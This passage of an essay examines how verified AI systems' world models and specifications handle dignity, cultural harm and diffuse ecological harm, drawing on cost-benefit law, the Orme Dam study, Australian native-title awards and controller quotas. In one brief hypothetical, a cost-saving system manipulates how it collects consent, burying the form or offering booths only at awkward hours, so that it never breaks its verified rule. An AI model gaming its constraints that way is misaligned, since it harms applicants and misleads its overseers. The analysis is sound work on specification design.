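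Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to carry out the analysis. If an important benefit has no price, they should do a break-even analysis, which works out how large the benefit would have to be for the regulation to be worth its cost. The office replaced the 2003 circular in 2023, but rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports. The reinstated text contains the instructions on break-even analysis that Sunstein quotes.

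The Justice Department used the method in 2010 for rules on accessible buildings. One requirement gave wheelchair users more space beside the toilet in single-user toilet rooms. With that space, they can move onto the toilet from the side, often without another person's help. The department could put a price on some benefits, but not on safety, independence and the avoidance of stigma and humiliation. It therefore calculated:

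break-even value per use = (yearly cost − yearly benefits with a price) / uses per year

For rooms with outward-opening doors, costs exceeded the priced benefits by $454 million over the life of the rule, or $32.6 million a year when spread over 54 years at a discount rate of 7%. The department expected 677 million uses a year, so the requirement would break even if each use brought unpriced benefits worth just under 5 cents. For rooms with inward-opening doors, the shortfall was $19.14 million a year for only 8.7 million uses, or about $2.20 per use. The department judged that the unpriced benefits were likely to be high and kept the requirement.

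The break-even value is about 46 times higher for doors that open inwards because building costs and the number of users differ. Avoiding humiliation presumably matters as much whichever way the door opens, so these figures don't estimate what dignity is worth.

The department did try to estimate the monetary value of avoiding stigma, using a study of public transport. About 80% of disabled people in the study used a separate dial-a-ride service, and the department supposed that the other 20% might have chosen ordinary transport partly to avoid stigma. It divided 1 by 0.8 to get 1.25, so it valued time saved by better access at 25% above the normal rate. This reduced the $454 million shortfall to $316 million. The department conceded that its formula might be too simple and left the premium out of its main analysis. That was wise, because a choice between two kinds of transport is weak evidence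 of how much people value using a toilet without help.

In its 2012 rule against prison rape, the department did put a dollar value on preventing a rape, but it didn't know how many rapes the rule would prevent. For the most serious category of abuse, it valued prevention at $310,000 to $480,000 per adult victim and $675,000 per juvenile. The lower adult figure came from a survey that asked the public what they would pay to prevent a rape, and the higher one came from legal compensation. The rule would cost $468.5 million a year. The department calculated that the rule would break even if it reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total.

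Sunstein thinks both analyses were broadly reasonable, but he says the department should have explained why it expected the prison rule to prevent at least 1,671 cases. He also objects that the survey asked about rape in general and asked the wrong people, since agencies normally value a reduction in risk by what those at risk would pay for it. But prisoners have little money, so their answers wouldn't reflect what rape does to them either, and Sunstein considers legal compensation the best measure available. People at a benefits office are in much the same position. Someone who can't afford food might offer 20 pence for a booth, and that amount would reflect her poverty more than her humiliation.

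Sunstein also warns that a cost per use can make a large sum look trivial. For an employee who uses a toilet twice a day, 300 days a year, $2 per use comes to $1,200 a year.

### Whether to price dignity

Sunstein accepts that dignity, health and money are different kinds of good, but he supports using numbers for practical reasons. A government that widens toilet rooms spends a specific sum on them whether or not anyone discusses the trade-off, and stating the numbers makes officials more consistent and easier to hold to account. If agencies can't estimate a benefit, he thinks they should look for a lower or upper bound, or compare it with something that already has a value. For example, agencies valued preventing one death at about $9 million, and Sunstein thinks it would be extravagant to value the dignity of wheelchair access more highly than a life. If neither approach works, he thinks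 agencies should at least state what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile.

In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, Bayefsky (2014) argues that agencies should weigh dignity against costs without giving it a price.

- Dignity is hard to separate from other goods. The 5 cents covered safety and independence as well, so even a survey showing that people would pay more wouldn't reveal a price for dignity.
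- A price is the wrong kind of value for dignity, however high it is. Bayefsky calls this mismeasurement, and considers it a fault even if it insults nobody.
- Analysts tend to carry a price from one context into another, and Bayefsky thinks it especially important to resist this with dignity.

Bayefsky defends not setting a price on dignity against the objection that an agency spending $32.6 million a year on it has already valued it at that amount or more. In Bayefsky's view, when people buy something at its price, the exchange leaves no loss uncompensated. But when an agency decides that it can't afford to protect someone's dignity, something of value is still lost, and declining to set a price acknowledges that loss. The idea dates back at least to 1785, when Kant wrote that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever is above all price has dignity.

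Bayefsky argues that jury awards for deaths and injuries don't necessarily show that pricing such losses is acceptable, because damages also have other purposes, such as deterrence. When someone has violated a right but the victim can't prove a loss, American courts also award nominal damages, typically one dollar, to record the violation without measuring it.

Bayefsky and Sunstein might well reach the same decision about a particular toilet room, since both want agencies to consider dignity and both accept that costs can sometimes outweigh it. They disagree about whether an agency should try to express dignity in money at all, and this matters more when a machine makes the decisions. Suppose the hall saves the benefits office 10 cents per applicant. A system that minimises total cost will choose the hall if modellers borrow 5 cents from the toilet rule as the price of a humiliation, and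 the booth if they borrow $2.20. Sunstein's method doesn't justify either choice, because a break-even value is a threshold for one rule, not a price to use elsewhere. But once the number is in a file, modellers may well treat it as a price, and Bayefsky's third reason is a warning against that.

If dignity is left without a price, agencies could cite it to justify any expensive rule, and little would remain of cost-benefit analysis. Posner, in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, notes that pollution sends people to hospital, where they undergo undignified procedures. Posner suspects that agencies can price dignity at least sometimes. As a safeguard, Bayefsky would make agencies specify in words which aspect of dignity is at stake. This disciplines officials who have to defend their reasons, but a verifier can't weigh a written explanation against a sum of money.

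Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, propose counting what other people would pay to see their moral values respected. The applicants' protection would then depend partly on how much the public cares about them. If the public thought that poor people deserved a little shame, the analysis might even favor the hall. But Posner and Sunstein say that preventing losses to people who care about moral values is not the main reason to protect those values.

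### Prohibitions instead of prices

A specification can avoid prices altogether by forbidding an act, such as asking about money in others' hearing without the applicant's consent. If c(t) is 1 when the model records consent, the rule is that e(t) may be 1 only when c(t) is 1. A verifier can check this for every history the model allows, and the rule applies whether the hall saves 10 cents or $10.

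Sunstein allows that rights may set a limit against torture that no benefit can override, but argues that trade-offs are unavoidable for rules like the one on toilets. His objection is weak for the benefits office, because booths are cheap, but stronger for old buildings, where a flat ban on inaccessible toilets could force owners to rebuild or close.

A general rule such as "never act without consent" would be unworkable. A self-driving car can't ask every pedestrian for permission to drive past, and a clinic can't ask an unconscious patient. Somebody has to list the acts that require consent, and the rule won't protect people from an act missing from that list, just as a harm ontology won't protect them from a harm it omits.

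The proof also concerns c, the recorded consent, which may differ from what the applicant wanted. Suppose that 40,000 applicants a year would refuse the hall if they felt free to, and that the system wrongly records consent for 2% of them. It then questions 800 people in public against their will without ever breaking the verified rule. Modellers could add the error rate to the model, but to measure it, somebody would have to interview a sample of applicants about what they had really wanted.

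The error rate may not stay at 2%, because a system that saves money by using the hall gains from every signature. It could put the consent form at the end of a long questionnaire, or offer booths only at seven in the morning. Some American laws address this by regulating the alternatives to consenting. According to Citron and Solove, federal health privacy law forbids making treatment conditional on agreeing to marketing uses of one's data, and California restricts charging higher prices to people who exercise their privacy rights. A verifier can check rules like these more easily than a rule about consent alone, because prices and waiting times are easier to observe than a state of mind.

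Whether consent is the right variable depends on what dignity means. In 2003, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, one of the sceptics cited in *Have You Seen Dignity?*, called dignity a useless concept, arguing that it meant no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. If Macklin is right, a good measure of free choice would cover most of what modellers need. But Rao finds in *Three Concepts of Dignity in Constitutional Law* that courts use several conceptions of dignity, which balance individual rights against community values in different ways. A specification based on consent would have allowed a dwarf-throwing show in which the man being thrown had agreed to it and wanted to keep his job, but France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on it in 1995.

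The benefits office could also drop the exception for consent and forbid questions about money where anyone else can hear. The verifier would then need only the variable for whether someone else is within earshot, and the system would gain nothing by collecting signatures. The system could no longer question the campaigner in front of the queue, though she could still tell the queue her story herself. The booth that greets applicants with an accusation would still pass verification.

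## Cultural harm and measurement on a common scale

Suppose a mining company moves a village of 400 people to make way for a pit. Every family gets a bigger house, a higher income and a doctor nearby, but the houses are in 20 towns. Within a few years, nobody holds the autumn ceremony, which needs singers from four related families, and the children stop speaking the village's language. A model with variables only for each person's housing, income and health would show all 400 people doing better and omit the loss of the ceremony and the language.

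Cultural harm is damage to the practices, places, language or relationships through which a group lives as that group. The group's members usually suffer too, but adding up their losses measures the harm poorly. When a language is lost, for example, the people who would have learned it include children who aren't born yet and can't report a loss. The total also grows with the number of people, so a culture of 400 would count for a tenth as much as a culture of 4,000, and a city's interests would nearly always outweigh a small group's.

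Even if cultures matter only because of what they do for people, modellers would need a variable for whether a ceremony still takes place. To leave nothing out, an account of every life, including future lives, would have to record this for each person.

Australian law treats cultural loss as a loss to the group. The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Northern Territory v Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), usually called Griffiths, which concerned land in the town of Timber Creek. The parties agreed that compensation for cultural loss should go to the Ngaliwurru and Nungali Peoples as a whole, that the number of members shouldn't affect the amount, and that the group should decide how to divide it.

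The court heard evidence about a causeway that somebody had built across the creek without asking. It hid a rock that belongs to the Dingo Dreaming, an ancestral being whose journey shaped that country. The causeway didn't qualify for compensation, but it helped the court understand the acts that did. Older men used the rock to teach boys at their initiation, and one of them told the court that they could no longer tell the full story. A list of injuries to individuals could easily miss this loss, because the damage is to what one generation passes on to the next.

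### The Orme Dam

For more than 40 years, the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams, wanted to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. The sociologist Espeland (1994) describes the case in *Legally Mediated Identity*. She worked for a year as a social analyst on the bureau's study of the dam and did fieldwork on the Fort McDowell reservation, where about 400 people lived, most of them Yavapai. The dam would have flooded most of the reservation, including the tribal cemetery and other sacred sites, and forced the residents to move. It would also have submerged archaeological sites and miles of rare riverside habitat.

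The government had removed the Yavapai from their land before. In February 1875, it marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles over snowy mountains to another tribe's reservation, and many died on the way. In 1903, President Theodore Roosevelt returned a small part of the Yavapai's land and promised that nobody would force them off it again.

None of the bureau's reports on the dam mentioned the Yavapai during the first 30 years of planning. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, required federal agencies to compare the effects of several alternatives before building anything significant. The bureau's first environmental statement on the wider water project, in 1972, still left the Yavapai out. A 1976 statement included them. In it, consultants reasoned that since the Yavapai had survived earlier removals, their culture had strong "survival elements"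 and would probably survive this one too. The bureau later withdrew that statement.

In 1978, the bureau began a new and much larger study. In her book on the case, *The Struggle for Water*, Espeland (1998) contrasts the bureau's older engineers, who were committed to the dam, with its younger staff, who were committed to "rational choice" methods. The younger staff included sociologists, biologists and decision experts. They knew that the bureau had often ignored information that was hard to quantify, and they wanted a model that would include more values, give the public a say and stand up in court.

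The study included a cost–benefit analysis in dollars and a survey that turned people's preferences into a number. It also included a "Social Well Being Account", which combined weighted ratings of effects as different as the removal of the Yavapai, the removal of some other residents and the reduction in floods into one figure for each plan. The example below uses invented numbers to show how such an account works. Each effect gets a score from −10 to 10, which the planners multiply by a weight before adding up the results.

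| Effect | Orme Dam | Other works |
|---|---|---|
| Flood protection | 9 | 7 |
| Removal of the Yavapai | −10 | 0 |
| Removal of other residents | −2 | −5 |
| Total with weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 | 2.60 | 3.45 |
| Total with weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 | 5.45 | 4.50 |

If the weight for other residents stays at 0.15, the dam wins whenever the weight for the Yavapai is below about 0.18. No fact about rivers or the Yavapai settles whether the right weight is 0.17 or 0.19. The bureau's real study gave the land a large weight and cited Yavapai history to justify it. But that history appeared only in a report few people saw, and the summary only compared Indian and non-Indian removals.

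The Yavapai rejected the idea that their land had a price. "The land is our mother," a teenager told Espeland. "You don't sell your mother." The government offered $33 million, or roughly $80,000 for each person on the reservation, and many well-meaning people urged the tribe to negotiate. Dobbin (1999), reviewing Espeland's book, writes that the newer planners assumed that people who said their land was not for sale were holding out for more money.

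Other objections concerned what the model left out. One man asked, "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'" The model compared future states of affairs, so it did not count Roosevelt's past promise. Government policy had also shaped the land's market price. For nearly 80 years, the government had refused to help develop the reservation because it expected to move the people. The dam's supporters then argued that the Yavapai were wasting the land.

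Most residents cooperated with the study because a boycott seemed too risky, but they didn't rely on it. In September 1981, nearly 100 of them walked 32 miles to the state capitol in Phoenix in heat of up to 110°F (43°C). They called the march the second Trail of Tears. Later that year, Interior Secretary James Watt decided against Orme Dam. He chose a plan to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere.

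Protest helped to save the Yavapai's land, but so did the planning procedure that they found insulting. According to Espeland, the planners worked out the alternative to Orme Dam only because the law obliged them to compare several plans. She thinks that if there had been no acceptable alternative, the government would surely have built the dam.

### Why officials turn to numbers

Espeland and Stevens, in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), define commensuration as comparing different things using a common metric. A teacher does this by marking an essay and a chemistry experiment out of 100, and an agency does it by stating the value of a wetland in dollars. Commensuration turns differences of kind into differences of amount. In the Yavapai case, it made the loss of a homeland look like a larger version of an ordinary house move.

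Two things can be comparable without being commensurable. Trainor (2006) explains in *Realms of Value* that people can often rank options as better or worse even when no common unit measures how much better. Trainor thinks the difference matters in practice because officials often base decisions on money and then tend to leave out values that money can't express.

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials calculate mainly to make their decisions look impersonal to outsiders who distrust them, rather than because numbers are more accurate. A fixed method of calculation leaves little visible room for favouritism. French state engineers in the nineteenth century had secure positions and could rely on their own judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its projects against railways, power companies and rival agencies, so it developed strict rules for cost–benefit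 analysis. In an earlier essay quoted by Espeland, Porter says that officials value quantitative rigour most when they need its "odor of objectivity".

The planners of the Orme study fit this account well. They were newcomers in an agency that engineers had dominated since 1902, the 1976 statement had been a public relations disaster, and they had to expect lawsuits. The same pressure may make a verified AI system attractive to a distrusted agency, since officials can point to the certificate.

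Porter's argument explains the appeal of numbers, but it doesn't show that they do harm. The bureau's older engineers had used their own discretion for 30 years, and the Yavapai had gained nothing from it. A weak group may be better off with a rigid procedure than relying on the goodwill of experts.

Sally Engle Merry's *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) studies indicators, the scores and rankings that sum up complicated conditions such as a country's record on human trafficking. Merry found that people who design indicators tend to use existing data, and that those with experience of earlier measurement systems have the most say in new ones. Once a ranking is published, readers see the rank and forget the judgements behind it. A modeller who wanted a variable for culture would probably start with an official register of heritage sites, because it already exists and has coordinates.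 Songs, obligations and places that nobody has registered would be missing. Merry wants people to keep using indicators, but together with close description of particular cases.

Critics of quantification often conflate three claims: that cultural harm can't be measured, that it can be measured but not traded against other goods, and that measuring it changes or insults what is measured. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

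### Whether cultural harm can be measured

Anyone with access to the records can measure some parts of cultural harm by counting destroyed sites, fluent speakers of a language, or the years since the last ceremony. People can also rank harms without numbers. When the Australian army wanted a bridge near Timber Creek, it first proposed a place close to a Dingo Dreaming site. A senior man refused but agreed to a second location further away, although he still worried about the fish Dreaming there.

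Adding up the damage to each part gives the wrong total when the parts depend on one another. The High Court of Australia compared the people's beliefs about their country to a single large painting, in which each building or road had punched a hole. One can't judge the damage from the area of the holes. Suppose a ceremony follows a track through ten sites, and people can still perform it if one is missing but not if three are. A model that scores each site as a tenth of the total would put the loss of three sites at 30%, even though people could no longer perform the ceremony. If three projects each destroy one site and officials approve them one at a time, each looks like a loss of 10%.

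A better model could include the dependence, if the people who perform the ceremony explained it. Modellers could also deal with some of what the Orme study missed by recording a promise as a fact about the past, much as the flag for public questioning did at the benefits office, and having the specification forbid any plan that breaks it. So variables could register some cultural harm. The claim that cultural harm can't be measured is more convincing as a claim about amounts, because nobody has a unit for what the boys at Timber Creek didn't learn.

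### Whether cultural harm can be traded against other goods

Any weight in a scheme like the bureau's implies a rate of exchange. In the example above, with a weight of 0.25 for the Yavapai and 0.60 for flood protection, about 4.2 points of extra flood protection would make up for the whole loss of the reservation. Many Yavapai denied that any amount of money or other land could make up for it.

Refusing $33 million doesn't prove this, since someone willing to sell for $100 million would have refused too. The planners' theory that the tribe was bargaining explains the refusal equally well, though it fits less well with the leaders' statements that they would never negotiate. The Yavapai cared about money in general but objected to selling that particular land. Some years later, they barricaded federal agents who had come to seize equipment from their casino, which greatly benefited the tribe.

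Communities elsewhere have agreed to payments. Members of the Timber Creek group had signed commercial contracts that required companies to pay if they damaged a sacred site. The Australian government argued that the trial judge should have considered these contracts when setting compensation. The High Court disagreed, partly because the sums were only advance estimates and some contracts also required the company to repair the damage. Accepting money for a harm doesn't mean the money makes up for it. A senior man at Timber Creek said that whoever built the causeway would have had to pay, "but that wouldn't fix the Dreaming up".

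Defenders of quantification reply that whatever is missing from a calculation counts as zero. The bureau's first 30 years strongly support them, and Espeland accepts that formal standing in the study was a big improvement for the Yavapai. But when people make the decision, they can still act on a value that the calculation omits. Trainor mentions the Kakadu Conservation Zone in Australia, where researchers had done a large survey of what people would pay to prevent mining. The government based its decision on Aboriginal concerns instead. An automated controller that picks the highest-scoring plan that passes its verifier cannot set the calculation aside as ministers can, so it does treat a missing value as zero.

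Measuring cultural harm in money may not help people who refuse to price it. In surveys like the one on Kakadu, some respondents object to the question and won't name a price. Analysts commonly leave these "protest bids" out of the average. If six people out of ten say $100 and four refuse, the average is $100, and the four people with the strongest objection have no effect on it.

The other common reply, Sunstein's, is that decisions imply trade-offs whether or not anyone states them. If Orme Dam had been the only way to prevent floods that would kill two people a year, an absolute rule against flooding the reservation would have been hard to defend to the families downstream.

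In 1981, however, other works could provide the protection. Planners have to look for such works if a rule puts the reservation off limits, but if the reservation is only given a weight, they can stop looking once the dam's total is high enough. So the case against trading is strongest when nobody has looked hard for alternatives yet, though it is at its weakest when lives depend on the choice.

### Whether measurement changes or insults a culture

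The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Espeland cites, argued that refusing to put a price on something can be part of having it. For example, someone who would sell a friendship for the right sum doesn't understand what a friend is. Espeland applies this to the Yavapai, whose belief that the land was beyond price was closely tied to being Yavapai. On this view, a planner who asks how much they want for the land misdescribes them, even if they name a very large sum.

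Whether it is insulting to put a number on cultural harm depends partly on when the number is set and what it is for. If a price is set beforehand, a developer knows what it must pay to do the damage. When a court awards a sum afterwards, it recognises that somebody did wrong, or at least that somebody is owed something, and Aboriginal groups in Australia have sought such awards. Numbers that aren't prices may cause no offence. For example, a tribe might itself count the speakers of its language to plan lessons.

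Espeland found that years of explaining why the bureau's categories didn't fit them made the Yavapai more articulate about their history and prouder of it, which critics of measurement might not expect. They still celebrated Watt's decision with a powwow every year. This doesn't excuse the procedure, since the benefit depended on the Yavapai winning, and a group that lost its land after the same ordeal would hardly be grateful for having become more articulate.

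### How Australian courts set a sum

Even if cultural loss has no unit, the judge in Griffiths put a figure of A$1.3 million on it. Between 1980 and 1996, the Northern Territory's 53 land grants and public works at Timber Creek damaged or ended the people's rights over about 127 hectares. To reach his figure, the judge identified these acts, then the people's connection with the land under their own laws, and then the effect of the acts on that connection. He heard evidence on the land itself.

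The judge gave particular weight to three facts: the government had built water tanks on the path of the Dingo Dreaming, some of the works affected neighbouring places, including a ritual ground, and each act chipped away at the whole. The judge also allowed for earlier damage from cattle stations and roads, and for the land the people could still use.

No formula connects these findings to A$1.3 million. The judge described the process as complex but essentially intuitive, and the High Court of Australia called the result a social judgement about what the Australian community would regard as fair. The courts calculated the economic part of the award as a percentage of the land's freehold value. The trial judge set it at 80%, the first appeal court at 65% and the High Court at 50%, which came to A$320,250 before interest. Neither appeal changed the cultural award. An appeal court will overturn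 such an award only if it is plainly excessive or rests on a legal error, and this one involved no calculation that the court could check for mistakes.

Later cases have tested how far the figure can guide other courts. In May 2026, the Federal Court of Australia awarded A$150 million for the cultural loss caused by the mining company Fortescue's iron ore mines (*Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)*, 2026). The judge compared the case with *Griffiths* and with an award earlier that year over a mine and port at McArthur River.

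| Case | Area | Cultural award | Award per hectare | Award if scaled by area from Griffiths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths | 1.27 km² | A$1.3 million | A$10,200 | |
| McArthur River | 130.7 km² | A$60 million, before a deduction of A$6 million | A$4,600 | A$134 million |
| Yindjibarndi | 563 km² | A$150 million | A$2,700 | A$576 million |

The Yindjibarndi got the least per hectare, although mining had destroyed 124 of their heritage sites and much of the land had been almost untouched before. Most of the 563 square kilometres lay outside the mines, which partly explains the low rate. Scaling the Griffiths award to the mining area alone gives about A$139 million, close to the actual award. But the judge used rates per hectare only as a rough check, and the McArthur River award was less than half of what the same scaling gives.

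The parties were much further apart on cultural loss. The Yindjibarndi corporation asked for A$1 billion, while the state and Fortescue suggested between A$5 million and A$10 million. All of them relied on Griffiths. Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026) reported that the state would appeal to seek legal clarity and that the Yindjibarndi had voted unanimously to challenge the amount. McNamara's *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling* (2026) reported that Fortescue also appealed in September.

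The awards show that a court can choose a sum when the alternative is to give people nothing for their loss. They are weak evidence that the sum measures anything, since informed parties starting from the same precedent can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

A court award is no better than the break-even values for toilet rooms as a price for modellers to use. The Yindjibarndi also claimed more than A$800 million for economic loss, based on a royalty of about 0.5%, which implies that the mines' output is worth at least A$160 billion over their lifetime. The court rejected that way of calculating economic loss. But if those figures are roughly right, the A$150 million award is only about 0.1% of the value of the ore, and a system that entered it as the cost of destroying the sites would always destroy them.

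### Knowledge that a community will not disclose

Valuing a place is difficult even when the modellers know about it, and some communities won't say where their important places are or what makes them important. A site may attract looters once it is on a map, and under some traditions only women, or only initiated men, are allowed to know its story.

Courts have partly worked around this. The judge in Griffiths heard some evidence under restrictions on the sex of those present. The High Court later accepted that it was hard to tell from the transcript what the witnesses had conveyed, because they conveyed part of it through gestures made on the spot. In the Yindjibarndi case, the Federal Court of Australia held back its full reasons so that the parties could remove culturally sensitive passages. A world model built from the public record would lack this material.

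A community can also lose its case because it keeps knowledge secret. In 1994, Australia's minister for Aboriginal affairs, Robert Tickner, banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia because of secret knowledge held by Ngarrindjeri women. The women had put the details in sealed envelopes that only women were allowed to read, so a female adviser read them instead of Tickner. The Federal Court overturned the ban, partly because Tickner hadn't considered the material himself. A royal commission then found that the women had invented the tradition, though those who asserted it had refused to give evidence. In 2001, after the bridge had opened, a Federal Court judge who had heard more from them was not persuaded that they had invented anything.

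Researchers on Indigenous data governance argue that communities should control data about themselves. The best-known statement of this view is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The alliance wrote them to complement the principles of open science, under which researchers should make data easy to find and reuse. Guaranteed safe AI is also meant to be open to outsiders, who should be able to audit the certificate and the model behind it. But a community with authority over its data may decide to keep a sacred site out of a model that outsiders can read.

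The modellers could protect a secret site without knowing exactly where it is. Suppose a mining company divides its lease into 1,024 squares, one of which contains the site. The community could mark out a zone of 64 squares and forbid digging anywhere in it. The verifier can check that rule, and outsiders learn only that the site is somewhere in the zone. But the company loses 64 squares instead of one, so it will press for a smaller zone.

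Alternatively, the community could keep the map and answer yes or no to each plan. But a company that could ask about any set of squares would halve the possibilities with each question and find the place after ten. To prevent this, the community would have to limit the number of questions or sometimes refuse plans that would do no damage. The company would then complain that nobody could check the refusals, and after Hindmarsh Island, a court might take that complaint seriously.

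A rule that forbids digging without the custodians' permission needs no secret knowledge, but somebody has to decide who the custodians are. The Yindjibarndi were divided over whether to reach an agreement with Fortescue, and their corporation also claimed compensation for that division. The court refused because the law compensates for the effects of the mining grants, and the division was not legally an effect of them. A specification that required consent could put the same pressure on a community, because a company could look for the faction most likely to sign.

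## Ecological harm spread over many small causes

Ecological damage is often easier to include in a world model than cultural harm because more of it can be measured. People can measure how much water a river carries, how warm it is and how many fish live in it, but they have no unit for the loss of a ceremony.

The easiest case has one source and one victim. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) opens with a factory that releases poison into a stream and a girl in the village below who drinks the water and dies. A specification could forbid the release. Measured carbon dioxide emissions are nearly as easy to handle. They do damage all over the world, but a tonne has much the same effect whichever chimney it comes from, so a model needs only the number of tonnes.

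Diffuse ecological harm is environmental damage made up of many small contributions, spread over places, species and time. For example, a marsh might dry out because hundreds of farms each pump a little water, a town paves its fields and the summers get hotter. The damage can't be traced to any one farm, and some of the birds may disappear only decades later. These changes are physical and, in principle, measurable. World models miss them because they cover a limited area and period, leave out fine detail and rely on the data modellers have.

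### Boundaries, time horizons, resolution and data

A model's boundary separates what it tracks from everything else. The Aral Sea in Central Asia, once the world's fourth-largest lake, lost most of its water after 1960 because Soviet planners diverted its tributaries to irrigate cotton and other crops. A model that covered only the irrigated fields could have predicted every harvest correctly without a variable for the sea.

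Moving the boundary can even turn a benefit into a harm. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites estimates that self-driving technology cuts a vehicle's operational emissions by 21% on average. But people travel more when travel is easier, and building the cars and roads also causes emissions. Over the full life cycle, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gases than other electric cars.

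The time horizon matters because species can take decades to die out after people destroy their habitat, a delayed loss that ecologists call an extinction debt. BirdLife International's *Time lags mean that current extinction rates are underestimated* describes a study of Kenyan forest fragments, where half of the expected losses took 23 to 80 years after isolation to occur. The decline was roughly exponential, so a model that stopped after ten years would register only 8% to 26% of the eventual loss. The right horizon also depends on the species. In European grasslands, researchers found an extinction debt among long-lived plants but no sign of one among short-lived butterflies over about 40 years.

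Resolution is the amount of detail in a model, and a model with too little detail can miss ecological harm. *How do habitat amount and habitat fragmentation drive time-delayed responses of biodiversity* (2021) compared records of birds and mammals in the Argentine Chaco with yearly woodland maps from 1985 to 2016. It found that past fragmentation affected where the animals lived more than recent fragmentation did. If a model keeps only the total area of woodland, one block of 1,000 hectares and 100 scattered blocks of 10 hectares count as the same state. Even a detailed map of today's woodland would leave out past fragmentation. Satellite images have a similar limit, because a forest looks much the same from above after hunters have killed most of its monkeys. Pérez-Ortiz writes that these images dominate environmental uses of AI, while soil health and interactions between species get little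 attention.

Sometimes the modellers know which variable they need but have no data for it. In German nature reserves, the weight of flying insects caught in traps fell by about three quarters between 1989 and 2016. Scientists know this largely because amateur entomologists around Krefeld had set the same kind of trap for decades. Few places have such records. Data on how one extinction leads to another are also scarce. Figueiredo (2019) found that researchers had rarely analysed the delayed extinction of species that depend on each other, such as a plant and its pollinator.

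### A thousand verified controllers

Suppose a river has a spare flow of 10,000 litres per second in summer, after the town and existing users have taken their share. A marsh downstream needs 6,000 litres per second of that flow. A company sells irrigation controllers to 1,000 farms. Each controller must draw less than 0.1% of the spare flow and leave enough for the marsh.

A controller that never draws more than 9.9 litres per second passes easily, because its world model contains no other controllers and so at least 9,990.1 litres per second remain. All 1,000 proofs are correct if no other controller draws water. But when every farm irrigates at once, the controllers take 9,900 litres per second, 99% of the spare flow, and the marsh gets 100.

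Adding the other controllers to each model doesn't solve the problem. A cautious modeller would assume that each of the other 999 could draw up to 9.9 litres. Together they could take 9,890.1 litres, so the marsh could dry out even if this controller drew nothing. The verifier would reject every plan, because no farm can protect the marsh from the others.

A shared limit does solve it. Let F be the spare flow, E the flow that the marsh needs, and qᵢ the quota of controller i. The quotas must satisfy:

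q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀₀₀ ≤ F − E

With these numbers, the controllers may take 4,000 litres in total, or 4 litres each if they share equally. The verifier can then check each controller against its own quota without modelling the others. But in a dry summer, the quotas have to fall as the river falls.

| Rule for each controller | Spare flow (litres per second) | Most they can take together | Least left for the marsh |
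|---|---|---|---|
| At most 9.9 litres | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| At most 4 litres | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| At most 4 litres, dry summer | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Equal share of what the marsh can spare, dry summer | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The fixed quotas for the Colorado River add up to more water than the river carries. A 1922 agreement gave each half of the basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. Since 2000, the river has supplied roughly 12 million a year. Every user could prove that it had stayed within its quota while the reservoirs emptied.

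Quotas therefore need an institution with legal power over the whole river. It has to measure the flow, decide how much the marsh needs, meter the pumps and stop anyone who takes too much. It also needs power over farms that have no verified controller, because 500 unlicensed wells drawing 4 litres each would take another 2,000 litres from the marsh. When new farms want water, it must refuse them or cut everyone's quota to make room. Equal shares are only one way to divide the water, and the owners of older farms might claim more. Every division that satisfies the formula protects the marsh equally well, so verification can't show which is fair.

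### Whether a contribution too small to notice is a harm

A farmer might say that 9.9 litres make no difference to a river. Philosophers have argued about this kind of excuse since the 1970s, often using an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns up the current on one victim until the pain is severe. Later, each presses a button that turns up the current on every victim by a thousandth of that amount. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes a difference that any victim can feel.

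Parfit concluded that these "harmless torturers" act wrongly because of "what the torturers together do", as the New Statesman quotes him. The philosopher Jeff McMahan told the magazine that this solution is disputable. It seems to imply that inflicting agony on one person is no worse than adding an undetectable amount of current to a thousand people.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, attacks the excuse. In Elga's example, each of 1,000 people can turn up a discomfort machine by one level, and the machine's only victim can't tell neighbouring levels apart. The excuse relies on the premises that no single step makes the victim worse off and that an act is permissible if it is certain not to make the victim worse off.

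Elga then compares two lotteries. One gives the victim an equal chance of each level from 0 to 999, and the other an equal chance of each level from 1 to 1,000. Replacing the lower lottery with the higher one raises the result by one level, whatever the draw. By the two premises, the replacement is permissible. Elga assumes that if it is permissible, the higher lottery is no worse for the victim, since nothing else is at stake. But both lotteries give levels 1 to 999 the same chances. The only difference is that the higher lottery replaces a one-in-1,000 chance of no discomfort with a one-in-1,000 chance of horrible discomfort, which is clearly worse. At least one premise must therefore be false.

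The excuse is even weaker for a river, because a marsh can dry out whether or not anyone feels the loss of 9.9 litres. In the example, 404 controllers can run safely and the 405th takes the marsh below its 6,000 litres. Kagan's reply to the excuse uses thresholds like this one. If a farmer thinks the number of other controllers running is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, their own controller has a one in 1,000 chance of taking the marsh below that level. The expected harm is a thousandth of the damage to the marsh, which is small but not zero. Shrader-Frechette (1987) similarly argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects better than Parfit's account does.

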